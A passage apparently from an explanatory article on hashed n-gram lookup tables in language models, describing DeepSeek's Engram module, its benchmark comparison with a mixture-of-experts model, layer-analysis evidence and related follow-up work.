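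The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tested the idea at a much larger scale with a module called Engram, described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026). Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitalisation, then looks up the last two and the last three tokens. It uses eight hash functions for each, so that two phrases rarely share all their table rows. A gate, a number between 0 and 1 calculated from the hidden state and the retrieved vector, then determines how much of that vector to add, so the model can ignore an entry that doesn't fit the context.

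They compared the Engram model with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many separate networks, only a few of which process each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. The Engram model had 55 of these networks in each layer instead of 72, and used the 5.7 billion parameters this freed for the table.

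| | Mixture of experts | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text (nats) | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 19.2 | 19.4 |

The loss fell by only 0.012 nats, since a model of this size has already learned most of what such a table contains. Benchmark scores improved more, but the gains were not mainly on factual questions, where a lookup table should help most. Cheng and colleagues say this is because the table frees the early layers for other work.

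Three of their measurements support that explanation. In a smaller model, a single table worked best at layer 2 and became less useful the deeper they placed it. When they applied the output layer to the hidden states of each layer, the early layers' predictions were closer to the final predictions in the Engram model than in the comparison model. The hidden states at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the comparison model.

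However, the last two results would also appear if the table supplied good predictions early and the layers after it did nothing new. A better test compared the two models at equal training loss, after further training on long texts. When several facts were hidden in a long text, the Engram model found 97% of them and the other model found 84%. This suggests the Engram model had more attention capacity left for distant context, though the difference was much smaller on some other long-text tests.

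The table also can't replace the rest of the network. In experiments with models of about 10 billion parameters, the loss was lowest when the table held about a fifth of the parameters that are idle for any given token. When it held about 60%, the advantage over a pure mixture of experts disappeared.

The two projects got different results on how best to connect a table to the model. In the speedrun, adding the vector directly worked better than using a gate, longer keys or several hash functions. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, removing the gate was among the most harmful changes. ClassicLarry cautions that the negative results apply only to that implementation. The difference in scale and the speedrun model's training time of less than two minutes may also matter.

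Other groups have since adopted similar designs. *Lngram* (2026) reports that adding either Engram or its own lookup table improved the overall performance of a 2-billion-parameter model. *NGM* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among the models that combine hashed n-gram tables with a gate.

Engram's gate opens most at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way", which gives some idea of what such a table ends up storing. When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off in the trained model, its TriviaQA score fell to 29% of its previous value, while its reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% to 93% of theirs. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of facts. But the comparison model answered nearly as many TriviaQA questions without any table, so a network can store the same facts in its layers. The drop shows how much this model had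 come to rely on the table during training.
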